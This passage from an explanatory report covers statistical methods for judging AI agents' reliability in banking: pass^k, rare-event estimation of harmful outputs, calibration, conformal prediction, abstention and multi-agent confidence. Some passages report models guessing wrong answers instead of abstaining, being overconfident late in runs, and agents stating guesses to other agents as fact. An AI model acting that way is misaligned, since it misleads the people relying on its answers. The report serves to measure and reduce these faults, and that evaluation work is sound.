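variance of the difference = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

Suppose model A gets 180 of 200 questions right and model B gets 172, a difference of 4 points. Treating the scores as unrelated gives a margin of error of 6.4 points, so the difference could easily be chance. Now suppose only A was right on ten questions, only B was right on two, and the models tied on the rest. Comparing the models question by question gives a margin of 3.4 points, so A is probably better.

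When models answer each question once, the gain is usually smaller than in this example. Wang calculated how large a difference must be to count as statistically significant on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for typical models that solve about half of them.

| Method | Smallest significant difference (points) |
|---|---|
| Unpaired | 11 |
| Unpaired, averaged over repeated answers | 8 |
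| Paired | 8 |
| Paired, averaged over repeated answers | 2–4 |

The bank needs question-by-question results for pairing, but leaderboards often publish only totals. Pairing also can't remove a grader's preference for one model's style. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that even a modest leftover bias can put the wrong model ahead when two are nearly tied.

### Succeeding every time

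Testers use pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task, to measure how reliably it can repeat the task. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and its attempts are independent, pass^8 is 0.9^8, or about 0.43. To estimate pass^k, testers run each task n times and count the successes, c. *WRIT* (2026) gives the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes as C(c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Averaging this share over all tasks gives the estimate of pass^k.

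Real results are usually higher than the independent figure because tasks differ in difficulty. If an agent always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest, its pass^8 is 90%. If it always succeeds on half of the tasks and has an 80% chance on each of the others, its average is still 90%, but its pass^8 is 58%. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites the result that made the measure well known, in which GPT-4o completed 61% of retail service tasks on one attempt and 25% on all eight, compared with the 2% that independent attempts would have given.

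In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. Programs checked whether the company's records ended up in the right state.

| Model | Success on one attempt (%) | Success on all 20 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50 | 47.53 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37 | 17.60 |
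| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70 | 10.93 |

If Claude Opus 5's attempts had been independent, it would have solved only 0.03% of the tasks on all 20 attempts. Its actual figure was higher, so its failures must be concentrated in certain tasks, which a bank can keep away from the agent. Qwen3.8-27B is harder to manage because it solved 89.35% of the tasks at least once but few of them every time. Many failed runs also made valid changes to the records and ended normally, with no error message. The users in this test were simulated and cooperative, so the figures may well be lower with real customers.

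### What zero failures can prove

Twenty successes in a row are weaker evidence than they seem. An agent that fails 14% of the time still has about a 5% chance of such a streak. In general, if an agent fails at rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

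(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 1%, which would mean 100 failures a day in a system that makes 10,000 decisions a day. To show that there is at most one failure a day, the bank would need 30,000 trials without a failure, all independent and typical of real use. The same arithmetic limits what a few hundred runs of a market simulation can show about rare crashes.

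### Estimating failures too rare to count

Testers can look for rare failures deliberately, but as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out, finding one failure is not the same as estimating its probability. Importance sampling does both by making failures more common and then correcting for it. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, altered the internal activity of five models so that they gave harmful answers more often. Each harmful answer then counted in proportion to how likely the original model was to produce it:

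weight = probability under the original model/probability under the altered model

Suppose the altered model gives a harmful answer in 50 of 500 samples, and each is 1,000 times less likely under the original. The estimate is 50 × 0.001/500, or one in 10,000. Across 313 harmful requests, the method matched estimates from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Repeated attempts do produce such failures. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when asked once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them over 10,000 attempts. A bank can use the method only if it has access to the model's internals, and the method will underestimate failures that the altered model rarely produces.

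Adaptive search changes the sampling and leaves the model as it is. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) pause the model partway through its answers and sample more continuations of the beginnings that seem most likely to end in failure. This breaks a rare event into steps that are common enough to measure. If one trading session in 100 takes an agent close to its limit, and one in 100 of those breaks it, the overall rate is one in 10,000. The method needs a reliable sign of approaching failure, and it may miss failures that come without warning.

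Extrapolation can work even when the test contains no failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, gave each request a risk score based on the probability p that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. They took the ten highest scores in a test and fitted a straight line:

log(share of requests scoring above s) ≈ a × s + b, where s = −log(−log p)

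Extending the line gives a forecast of the worst request in a much larger set. To check the method, researchers generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, made forecasts from small samples and compared them with results from the remaining requests. Forecasts that used 900 requests to predict the risk among 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of cases. This accuracy is useful for deciding whether a danger deserves attention, but rough for setting limits, since a forecast of ten failures a day could mean anywhere from one to 100.

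The forecast assumes the line stays straight far beyond the data. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) proposes checks for a related way of fitting extremes, including whether the result changes when the analyst moves the cut-off for what counts as extreme. The forecast also assumes that the test contains the kinds of request that cause the worst failures in use. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. A bank that tests its agent only on calm trading days could make the same mistake, because those scores may contain no information about how it behaves in a panic.

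## How can a model's confidence in a single answer be measured and used?

A failure rate describes an agent's answers as a group, but a trader deciding whether to act on one recommendation needs a confidence figure for that recommendation and some evidence that such figures can be trusted.

### Calibration error and the Brier score

Let c be the model's confidence in an answer, and let Y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model is calibrated if, for every level of confidence p that it uses,

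Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p

If a model is perfectly calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model is from this ideal. The analyst groups answers with similar confidence and finds the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of right answers. ECE is the average of these gaps, with larger groups given more weight. The Brier score is the average of (c − Y)² over all answers, where c is the model's confidence and Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so it needs no groups. Both measures are zero for a perfect forecaster.

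Suppose the trading agent makes ten forecasts about bond prices. It has 90% confidence in five of them, and four of those turn out right. It has 60% confidence in the other five, and two turn out right.

| Confidence | Outcome | Forecasts | Squared error of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Right | 4 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 90% | Wrong | 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 60% | Right | 2 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 60% | Wrong | 3 | 0.36 | 1.08 |
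| All | | 10 | | 2.25 |

ECE = 5/10 × |0.90 − 0.80| + 5/10 × |0.60 − 0.40| = 0.15

Brier score = 2.25/10 = 0.225

The agent was overconfident by 15 percentage points on average. More than a third of its Brier score came from one wrong forecast made with 90% confidence, because squaring the errors penalises confident mistakes heavily.

ECE depends on how the analyst groups the answers. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) warn that the number of groups and the way answers are divided among them can change which method scores best. Small groups also make a perfectly calibrated model look miscalibrated. With five answers at 90% confidence, the closest possible accuracies are 80% and 100%, so the measured gap is at least ten points.

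### Calibrated but useless forecasts

A model that always reports its average accuracy as its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help anyone choose between its answers. The agent got six of its ten forecasts right. If it had given all ten 60% confidence, its ECE would have been zero, but the trader could not have used the scores to tell which forecasts were more likely to be right.

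The Brier score partly captures this problem. The constant forecaster scores 0.24, slightly worse than the overconfident agent's 0.225. The score splits into three terms:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + variance of the outcomes

For the agent, this is 0.025 − 0.040 + 0.240. Resolution measures how far the groups' success rates (80% and 40% here) are from the overall rate of 60%. The constant forecaster has no miscalibration and no resolution, so only the 0.240 from the outcomes themselves remains.

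Analysts also measure ranking with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. The ten forecasts contain 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The agent ranks 12 pairs correctly, ties on 10 and gets 2 the wrong way round, so its AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71. The constant forecaster ties on every pair and scores 0.5, the same as chance. AUROC has the opposite weakness to ECE because it does not measure calibration. Halving every confidence figure would ruin the calibration without changing the ranking, so a buyer needs both kinds of measure.

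### Ways to obtain a confidence figure

When a trader asks an agent what year a bond matures, the simplest way to get a confidence figure is to ask the model to include one in its answer. This works with any model and takes little extra computation, but no theory links the figure to how often the model is right. Lin and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which large models were roughly calibrated on multiple-choice questions, while further training on human feedback could make their stated confidence less reliable and too high. A bank can use past results to correct a consistent bias. If answers given with 90% confidence have been right 80% of the time, it can treat a stated 90% as 80%.

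Token probabilities can be used to measure a model's confidence in an answer. A model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.36. Longer answers get lower products even when they are right, so analysts often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead, which here is the cube root of 0.36, or 0.71. This method needs access to the probabilities, and Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) note in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* that most leading models do not consistently provide them. The model also splits its probability between different wordings of the same answer, such as "2031" and "The bond matures in 2031". The probability of either wording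 therefore understates the model's confidence in the answer.

Another method is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and count how often the answers agree. If six of ten answers give the year 2031, the confidence in that answer is 60%. This method needs only the text of the answers, but generating ten answers takes ten times as much computation as generating one. It also fails when the model has learned a false fact, because all ten answers may then give the same wrong year.

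Counting agreement is easy for a year but hard for a sentence, since ten answers can have ten different wordings. Semantic entropy deals with this by measuring how widely the answers vary in meaning. The analyst samples several answers, uses a language model to group those that mean the same thing, and calculates

entropy = −Σ q × log₂ q

where q is the share of answers in each group. Suppose six answers mean 2031, three mean 2033 and one means 2035. The entropy is about 1.3 bits. If the analyst treated all ten wordings as different answers, it would be 3.3 bits and the model would seem far more confused than it is. The result is a measure of spread, so the bank has to check it against past answers before reading it as a probability. Trading orders are also harder to group than sentences. Lin and colleagues point out that whether two actions are equivalent depends on their consequences, and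 an order to sell now may have very different consequences from an order to sell at the close.

A probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers produced by a model's internal layers to predict whether the model's answer is right. Researchers train it on questions with known answers. Once trained, it adds little computation. It can pick up information that the output lacks. For example, in a study cited by Lin and colleagues, small probes separated questions that nobody could answer from questions that a larger model could. A probe requires access to the model's internals and a supply of labelled answers. It may also learn patterns peculiar to those answers, so a probe trained on questions about government bonds may fail on questions about company loans.

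An ensemble consists of several models trained separately on the same task. Their average forecast is the confidence, and their disagreement is an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Training several large language models is very expensive, so researchers usually vary a small add-on to a single model instead. Members that share most of their training tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

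Oh and colleagues compared token likelihood, the entropy of the token probabilities and stated confidence on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks. They averaged each measure over the agent's whole conversation and checked how well it separated successful from failed tasks. Judging a whole task this way is harder than judging one answer.

| AUROC | Token likelihood | Token entropy | Stated confidence |
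|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 0.597 | 0.580 | 0.575 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 0.624 | 0.611 | 0.685 |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 0.469 | 0.468 | 0.523 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 0.645 | 0.664 | 0.580 |

No method was consistently best, and many of the results were close to 0.5, the score expected from random guessing. The measures had a statistically significant relation to success only for GPT-4.1 on telecom tasks. Kimi-K2.5 succeeded on 96.5% of its telecom tasks, so its scores there depend on very few failures. Newer models may do better, but a bank would need to check any of these measures on its own cases before relying on it.

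### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a confidence figure, even a poor one, into a set of answers that contains the true one at a chosen rate. Suppose the agent gives probabilities that a bond's price will rise, stay about the same or fall over the next week. The bank wants sets that contain the actual outcome 90% of the time.

In the most common version, split conformal prediction, the bank sets aside 99 past cases that played no part in training the model. For each case it calculates a score:

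score = 1 − probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred

A high score means that the model gave a low probability to the outcome that occurred. The bank sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as its cutoff. Suppose this is 0.70. For a new bond, the set then includes every outcome with a score of at most 0.70, which means a probability of at least 30%. If the model gives 55% to a fall, 35% to no change and 10% to a rise, the set contains a fall and no change. If it gives 92% to a fall, the set contains only a fall.

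The choice of the 90th score follows from a simple argument about ranks. Together with the new case there are 100 scores. If the new case is like the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100. It is at or below the cutoff exactly when its rank is 90 or lower, which happens with probability 90/100. With n calibration cases and an accepted miss rate of α, the cutoff is the score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and the guarantee is

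Pr(the set contains the true answer) ≥ 1 − α

The argument holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, though a poor model gets larger sets. It requires exchangeability, meaning that the 100 cases were equally likely to arrive in any order.

The 90% is an average over all the cases the bank might meet and may not hold for a particular kind of bond. If 80% of the bonds are government bonds and their sets contain the true outcome 95% of the time, the sets for the remaining company bonds could contain it only 70% of the time, since 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. The bank can calibrate each type separately, but then it needs enough past cases of each.

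A trader who acts only on sets with a single outcome faces a similar problem. Sets that contain all three outcomes never miss, so if a fifth of the sets are like this, an overall miss rate of 10% means the other four-fifths miss 12.5% of the time. The guarantee also averages over the choice of calibration cases. With 99 of them, the long-run share of sets that contain the true outcome varies from one cutoff to another with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so a bank could easily end up with 87% or 93%.

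### When the market changes

Suppose all 99 calibration cases come from years of falling interest rates, when bond prices mostly rose. Rates then start to climb and prices fall, but the model still gives a high probability to rising prices, so its scores increase. If 30% of the new scores are above the 0.70 cutoff, the sets contain the true outcome only 70% of the time. The cutoff hasn't changed and the sets look no larger than before, so traders get no warning until the misses accumulate.

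Exchangeability can fail in calmer times too. Cases from the same week are affected by the same news, and a bank's own trades affect the prices it predicts next. An agent's later steps depend on its earlier ones, which Lin and colleagues list as a limitation of using conformal sets with agents.

Adaptive versions update the cutoff as results come in. A common one replaces the fixed miss rate α with a working value αₜ that changes after every prediction:

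αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ × (α − missₜ)

Here missₜ is 1 if the set did not contain the true outcome and 0 otherwise, and γ controls the speed of adjustment. With α = 0.10 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the working value by 0.045, which makes the next set larger, and a success raises it by 0.005. These changes cancel out when there is one miss for every nine successes.

This rule works without exchangeability. Adding up the changes over T predictions shows that the actual miss rate differs from α by the total change in the working value divided by γT. The working value can't drift far, because the set includes every outcome once the value falls to zero and no outcome once it reaches one. If the value starts at 0.10, the actual miss rate must be within 0.95/(0.05 × T) of the target. This bound is 1.9 percentage points after 1,000 predictions. After 250, roughly a year of trading days, it is 7.6 points, so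 the rule guarantees only a miss rate between 2.4% and 17.6%.

The adaptive method guarantees only a long-run average error rate, so the misses may still cluster in the worst week of the year. A larger γ makes it react faster but also makes the prediction sets vary more in size. The method also requires the true outcome soon after each prediction, which is possible when predicting a bond's price next week but often not when predicting loan defaults, which may take years to occur.

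### When a model should abstain

Even a calibrated model makes mistakes. Lin and colleagues cite a mathematical result that a language model calibrated to its training text must invent some facts of the kind that appear only once in that text. A bank prevents errors by acting on the model's confidence, for instance by having the agent look up the fact, ask a question or pass the case to a person. In selective answering, the model answers only when its confidence is above a threshold.

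The confidence threshold should depend on costs. Suppose an agent decides loan applications, a wrong decision costs the bank £2,000 on average, and a review by a loan officer costs £100. With confidence c, the expected cost of letting the agent decide is (1 − c) × £2,000, which is less than the cost of a review when c is above 95%. If loan officers are wrong 3% of the time, the expected cost of a referral rises to £160 and the threshold falls to 92%.

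Suppose the agent is calibrated and the officers make no mistakes. Across 1,000 applications, the agent has 99% confidence in 600 of its decisions, 90% in 300 and 70% in 100.

| Policy | Decided by the agent | Wrong decisions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent decides everything | 1,000 | 66 | £132,000 |
| Officers decide everything | 0 | 0 | £100,000 |
| Agent refers cases below 95% | 600 | 6 | £52,000 |
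| Same rule, but the agent gives 97% to the middle group | 900 | 36 | £82,000 |

In the last row, poor calibration adds £30,000 to the cost because the agent decides 300 applications that it should have referred, although the ranking of the cases is unchanged. Analysts can compare thresholds with a risk–coverage curve, which plots the error rate among decided cases against the share of cases decided. Here the error rate is 1% when the agent decides 60% of cases, 4% at 90% and 6.6% at 100%.

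In real lending, approving a bad loan usually costs more than refusing a good one, so approvals need a higher confidence threshold than refusals. Abstaining can also lose money. A trading agent that stops halfway through selling a position leaves the bank holding the rest, possibly while the price is falling.

### How often leading models guess

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, tests whether models abstain when they don't know a fact. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as business, law and health (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. Another AI model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking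 Methodology*, the current version has 3,000 questions, which models answer once each, without tools.

The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is easy to misread, because it leaves out correct answers. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

hallucination rate = incorrect/(incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

A rate of 50% therefore means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of the questions it did not get right. Suppose one model gets 40 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 40. Its rate is 20/60, or 33%. A second model gets 80 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 10. Its rate is 10/20, or 50%, although it gave half as many wrong answers.

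The table combines results from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (28 October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (17 November 2026). Effort is the setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Max | 59 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Max | 55 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Max | 50 |
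| GPT-6 Astra | Max | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4 |

Each company has its own effort scale, so "high" for a Google model and "max" for an OpenAI model may involve very different amounts of reasoning, and it is hard to say how much of the gap comes from the models themselves. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because Claude Opus 5.5's rate is based on the roughly 1,000 questions it did not answer correctly, which gives a margin of error of about 3 points.

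Developers can reduce guessing without lowering accuracy. In September, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported a guessing rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra on the earlier version of the test, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while accuracy rose by 4 points. The improvement did not continue, as GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59% is higher than its predecessor's. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon also guesses more often than Argon, although it answers 58% of the questions correctly, 10 points more than Argon.

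Companies also use the term "hallucination rate" for other measures. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2% and later 2%. Both figures are so far below the 51% for the same model that they almost certainly come from a different kind of test, so a buyer can't compare them with it.

AA-Omniscience also has a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. A model that always abstains scores zero. Since a wrong answer subtracts as much as a right one adds, guessing raises the expected score whenever the model's chance of being right is above 50%. The loan example needed 95%, which corresponds to a penalty of 19 points for each wrong answer. Carbon leads Argon by 54 to 46 on the published score, but with the heavier penalty Argon would score about 8 and Carbon about −30. Claude Opus 5.5, whose published score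 of 48 implies wrong answers to about 17% of all questions, would fall below −200. By that standard, a bank would do better with a model that never answered than with either Carbon or Opus. However, the models might have abstained more often if the instructions had stated such a penalty, and a bank's agent could look up many of the facts that these models had to recall.

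## What happens to uncertainty over many steps and many agents?

A bank's agent might look up a bond's terms, calculate a position and then place an order. Even if its confidence at each step is perfectly calibrated, the bank can't work out from those figures alone how likely the whole task is to succeed.

Lin and colleagues show this with an agent that takes two steps. Each step succeeds half the time and the agent reports 50% confidence in each, so it is calibrated. Multiplying the two confidences gives a 25% chance that both steps succeed. But if a single coin toss decides both steps, and heads makes both succeed, the true chance is 50%. If heads makes only the first step succeed and tails only the second, the true chance is zero.

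Multiplying is safe only when the steps are independent. If two steps succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their outcomes have correlation ρ, then

Pr(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

In the example this equals 0.25 + 0.25ρ, which rises from 0 to 0.5 as ρ goes from −1 to 1. An agent's steps are rarely independent, because each step uses the results of earlier ones. A trading agent that misreads a bond's maturity date will probably get both the valuation and the order wrong.

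### Calibrating a step and calibrating a whole run

A trajectory is the sequence of an agent's actions and the observations it receives. Step-level calibration means that when an agent gives steps a confidence of p, a share p of them succeed. Trajectory-level calibration applies to the forecast probability that the whole task will succeed, made at a checkpoint such as the end of the fifth step. Of the runs given a forecast of r at that checkpoint, a share r must eventually succeed. Lin and colleagues require this at each checkpoint separately, so that overconfidence late in a run can't cancel out underconfidence early on.

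Multiplying step probabilities gives the exact chance that a whole task succeeds if each probability is the chance that a step succeeds given that all earlier steps did. If that chance is always 99%, the task succeeds about 90% of the time with 10 steps, 61% with 50 and 37% with 100.

These products are calculated as if one failed step ruins the task, but an agent that can retry may still succeed. If a lookup works 80% of the time and the agent can repeat it once, the chance of success rises to 96%, provided the agent notices the failure and the attempts are independent. The bank should therefore compare a trajectory forecast with the task's final result, not with the product of the step results.

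### Uncertainty from tools and from earlier steps

Some of an agent's uncertainty comes from outside the model. A price feed may be out of date, or two search results may contradict each other, and no measurement of the model's confidence will reveal this. The agent can sometimes reduce this uncertainty by repeating a query or checking a second source. People add uncertainty too. When Oh and colleagues used an agent's own model to estimate how predictable a simulated user's messages were, the estimates differed markedly from those of the model that had written the messages.

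Uncertainty also accumulates, because later steps build on earlier mistakes, but it can fall when the agent asks a question or finds a missing fact. A drop in measured uncertainty doesn't always mean a run will succeed. On telecom tasks, Oh and colleagues found that average uncertainty fell more sharply towards the end of failed runs than of successful ones. One possible reason is that an agent also becomes more certain when it settles on a wrong plan.

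### Ways of combining step confidences

If a run has five steps with confidences of 95%, 90%, 60%, 95% and 90%, its overall confidence depends heavily on the rule for combining them.

| Rule | Result (%) | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 44 | Steps are independent, and one failure ruins the task |
| Minimum | 60 | The weakest step decides the outcome |
| Plain average | 86 | All steps matter equally, and strong steps make up for weak ones |
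| Weighted average, half the weight on step three | 76 | The analyst knows which steps matter most |

If the third step really has a 60% chance of success and its failure ruins the task, the task can't succeed more than 60% of the time. The two averages are therefore useful only for ranking runs, unless the analyst uses past results to convert them into probabilities.

Multiplying per-step probabilities can overstate or understate the chance that every step is right. If an agent reports 95% confidence but is right 90% of the time, it is off by only 5 points at each step, yet after ten steps the product is 60% when the true figure is 35%. Lin and colleagues measured this effect on chains of four mathematics or trivia questions, where calibration errors of 0.16 to 0.20 on single answers grew to between 0.36 and 0.53 for the whole chain. Dependence between steps usually makes the product too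 low. In ALFWorld, a simulated household in which agents carry out tasks, multiplying one model's actual success rates over 20 steps gave a 49% chance of making no wrong move, but the real figure was 62%.

*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) compared several rules across five models and four sets of tool-use tasks. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom tasks, the probability of the first action predicted success with an AUROC of 0.23, far worse than random guessing, while the average over all turns scored 0.73. The margins of error were often around 0.10 or more, but such a large difference suggests that a bank can't choose a rule without testing it.

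Their strongest method often didn't combine steps at all. They ran each task three more times and had another model judge whether the new runs reached the same outcome as the original. But no method was reliable for every model and task, and repeating whole runs is expensive. It can also be impossible in live use, since a trading agent can't place the same order four times to compare the outcomes.

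### Confidence late in a run

Lin and colleagues extended expected calibration error to checkpoints so that it can measure calibration along a run. The calculation is the same as for single answers, except that it compares every forecast made during a run with that run's final result.

They tested four models on HotpotQA and ALFWorld. HotpotQA asks questions that require facts from several articles. Agents had at most six steps to answer each question, and up to 50 steps for each ALFWorld task. The gaps below are the stated chance of success minus the actual success rate, so positive numbers mean overconfidence.

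| Model and task | Runs | Success (%) | Gap early in the run (points) | Gap late in the run (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 300 | 65.7 | −9.6 | +28.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 300 | 71.7 | +24.5 | +60.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 512 | 51.4 | −11.7 | +42.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 416 | 31.7 | +30.1 | +83.2 |

All four models were badly overconfident late in their runs, though Gemini's late figure comes from only 13 checkpoints. For Qwen2.5-32B, a standard correction fitted to all checkpoints together cut the pooled calibration error from 0.125 to 0.028 but hardly changed the late overconfidence, so a bank that looked only at the pooled error would wrongly conclude that it had fixed the agent.

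In ALFWorld, a baseline that used only the step number distinguished successful runs from failed ones better than the models' stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.755 against 0.533 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.768 against 0.293 for Llama. Llama's confidence tended to be higher when the run was going to fail. The step number is informative there because successful runs finish early, so an agent still working at step 40 will probably fail. Failed runs also contribute more checkpoints, which favours the baseline.

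On HotpotQA, most runs took about three steps, and the step number carried little information. Gemini's stated confidence beat the baseline at ranking but was much worse calibrated. For Qwen2.5-32B, the difference in ranking was too small to be conclusive. Only the two small open models attempted the long tasks, so it is unknown how large the late overconfidence is in today's leading models.

Few benchmarks have the data to trace where a run went wrong. Oh and colleagues surveyed 44 agent benchmarks and found that only four graded every turn.

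### Learning from the whole run

An analyst can also learn a rule from past runs instead of fixing one in advance. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) describes each run with 48 features calculated from token probabilities, including how confidence changes between steps, how much it varies within a step, its level at the start and end, and the number of steps. A linear model then turns these features into a probability of success. The method assumes that the signs of failure in past runs will also appear in new ones.

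The table compares the version that keeps only the most useful features against two simpler methods on three question sets: simple facts (SimpleQA), graduate-level science (GPQA), and very hard expert problems (HLE).

| | SimpleQA | GPQA | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, stated confidence | 0.121 | 0.454 | 0.656 |
| Calibration error, last step rescaled | 0.071 | 0.139 | 0.436 |
| Calibration error, whole run | 0.068 | 0.102 | 0.031 |
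| AUROC, stated confidence | 0.655 | 0.593 | 0.614 |
| AUROC, whole run | 0.752 | 0.706 | 0.644 |

On SimpleQA, rescaling the confidence of the last step gave nearly the same calibration as using the whole run. The improvement on HLE was much larger, but the ranking improved only slightly, so most of the gain came from lowering forecasts that were far too high.

The learned rule didn't always transfer to other datasets. When Zhang and colleagues trained it on SimpleQA and applied it to GPQA, the calibration error was 0.304, three times as high as when they trained it on GPQA itself. Training on seven datasets worked better. On GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants that this rule had not seen, its error was 0.118, compared with 0.142 for a rule trained on GAIA. The GAIA-trained rule was still better at ranking runs, with an AUROC of 0.686 against 0.647. A bank would therefore benefit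 from collecting its own labelled runs, even if it starts with a general rule.

### When several agents agree

A bank might try to catch errors by having three agents answer the same yes-or-no question about a bond. If both answers are equally likely beforehand and each agent is right 80% of the time, the odds that one agent's answer is right are 4 to 1. If the agents err independently and all three agree, the odds multiply to 64 to 1, a probability of 98.5%. If they always make the same mistakes, the odds stay at 4 to 1.

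The classical case for majority voting depends on voters making independent errors. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) notes that shared training data, similar prompts and conversation between agents all undermine this independence. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a comparison of more than 350 models in which two different models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

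Conversation can make the dependence much stronger. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) had three agents answer questions and then either debate for twelve rounds or revise their answers alone. It expresses the correlation between the agents' results as an equivalent number of independent voters, which is three when the agents err independently and one when they are always right or wrong together. After debate, the three agents were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when each worked alone. Agreement after debate can therefore be weaker evidence that an answer is correct, even when debate improves the group's decisions. Debate did produce better decisions than solitary revision for Llama, whose accuracy fell when it revised alone, but the gains for Qwen and Gemma were inconclusive.

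False consensus occurs when agents settle on a shared wrong answer. In an example from *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), seven agents judged the false claim that spiders run towards people for protection when they sense danger. The agents disagreed at first, but all seven accepted the claim by the third round. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) counts a false consensus only if the share of agents likely to adopt a false claim stays above a set level for several rounds, which excludes brief swings of opinion.

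Agents also tend to leave their uncertainty out of the messages they send. One agent may be 60% sure that a bond matures in 2031 but write that it does. A second agent uses that date to value the bond, and a third sees the date in both agents' messages and treats the repetition as confirmation. Uncertainty is also lost when an agent saves a guess to memory and later reads it back as a fact. Lin and colleagues describe DebUnc, a method that attaches the sender's uncertainty to each message, but they warn that sharing confidence figures may encourage agents to defer to whichever agent seems most certain.

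Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, look for false consensus by comparing two matched panels of agents, one that communicates and one that does not. Their method raises or lowers the confidence in an answer according to how much communication changed the dependence between the agents. Across five benchmarks, this adjustment made confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A bank could apply the simplest version of this idea by recording each agent's answer before the agents see one another's.

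### Scoring a network of agents

*UMAS* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) calculates one uncertainty score for a whole system of agents by treating the system as a graph. The graph has a point for each agent's response in each round and an arrow wherever one agent read another's response. The calculation starts with the logarithm of the probability the model gave to each response, a negative number that is closer to zero when the model is more confident.

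When an agent revises its answer, UMAS compares the confidence of each agent it consulted with its own previous confidence:

relative confidence = (peer's confidence − agent's confidence)/agent's confidence

The method squeezes this number into the range from 0 to 1 with the function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), averages it over all peers and subtracts the average from 1. The result is a trust weight w, which is higher when the peers were more confident than the agent. The agent's confidence then becomes

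updated confidence = (1 − w) × old confidence + w × confidence in the new response

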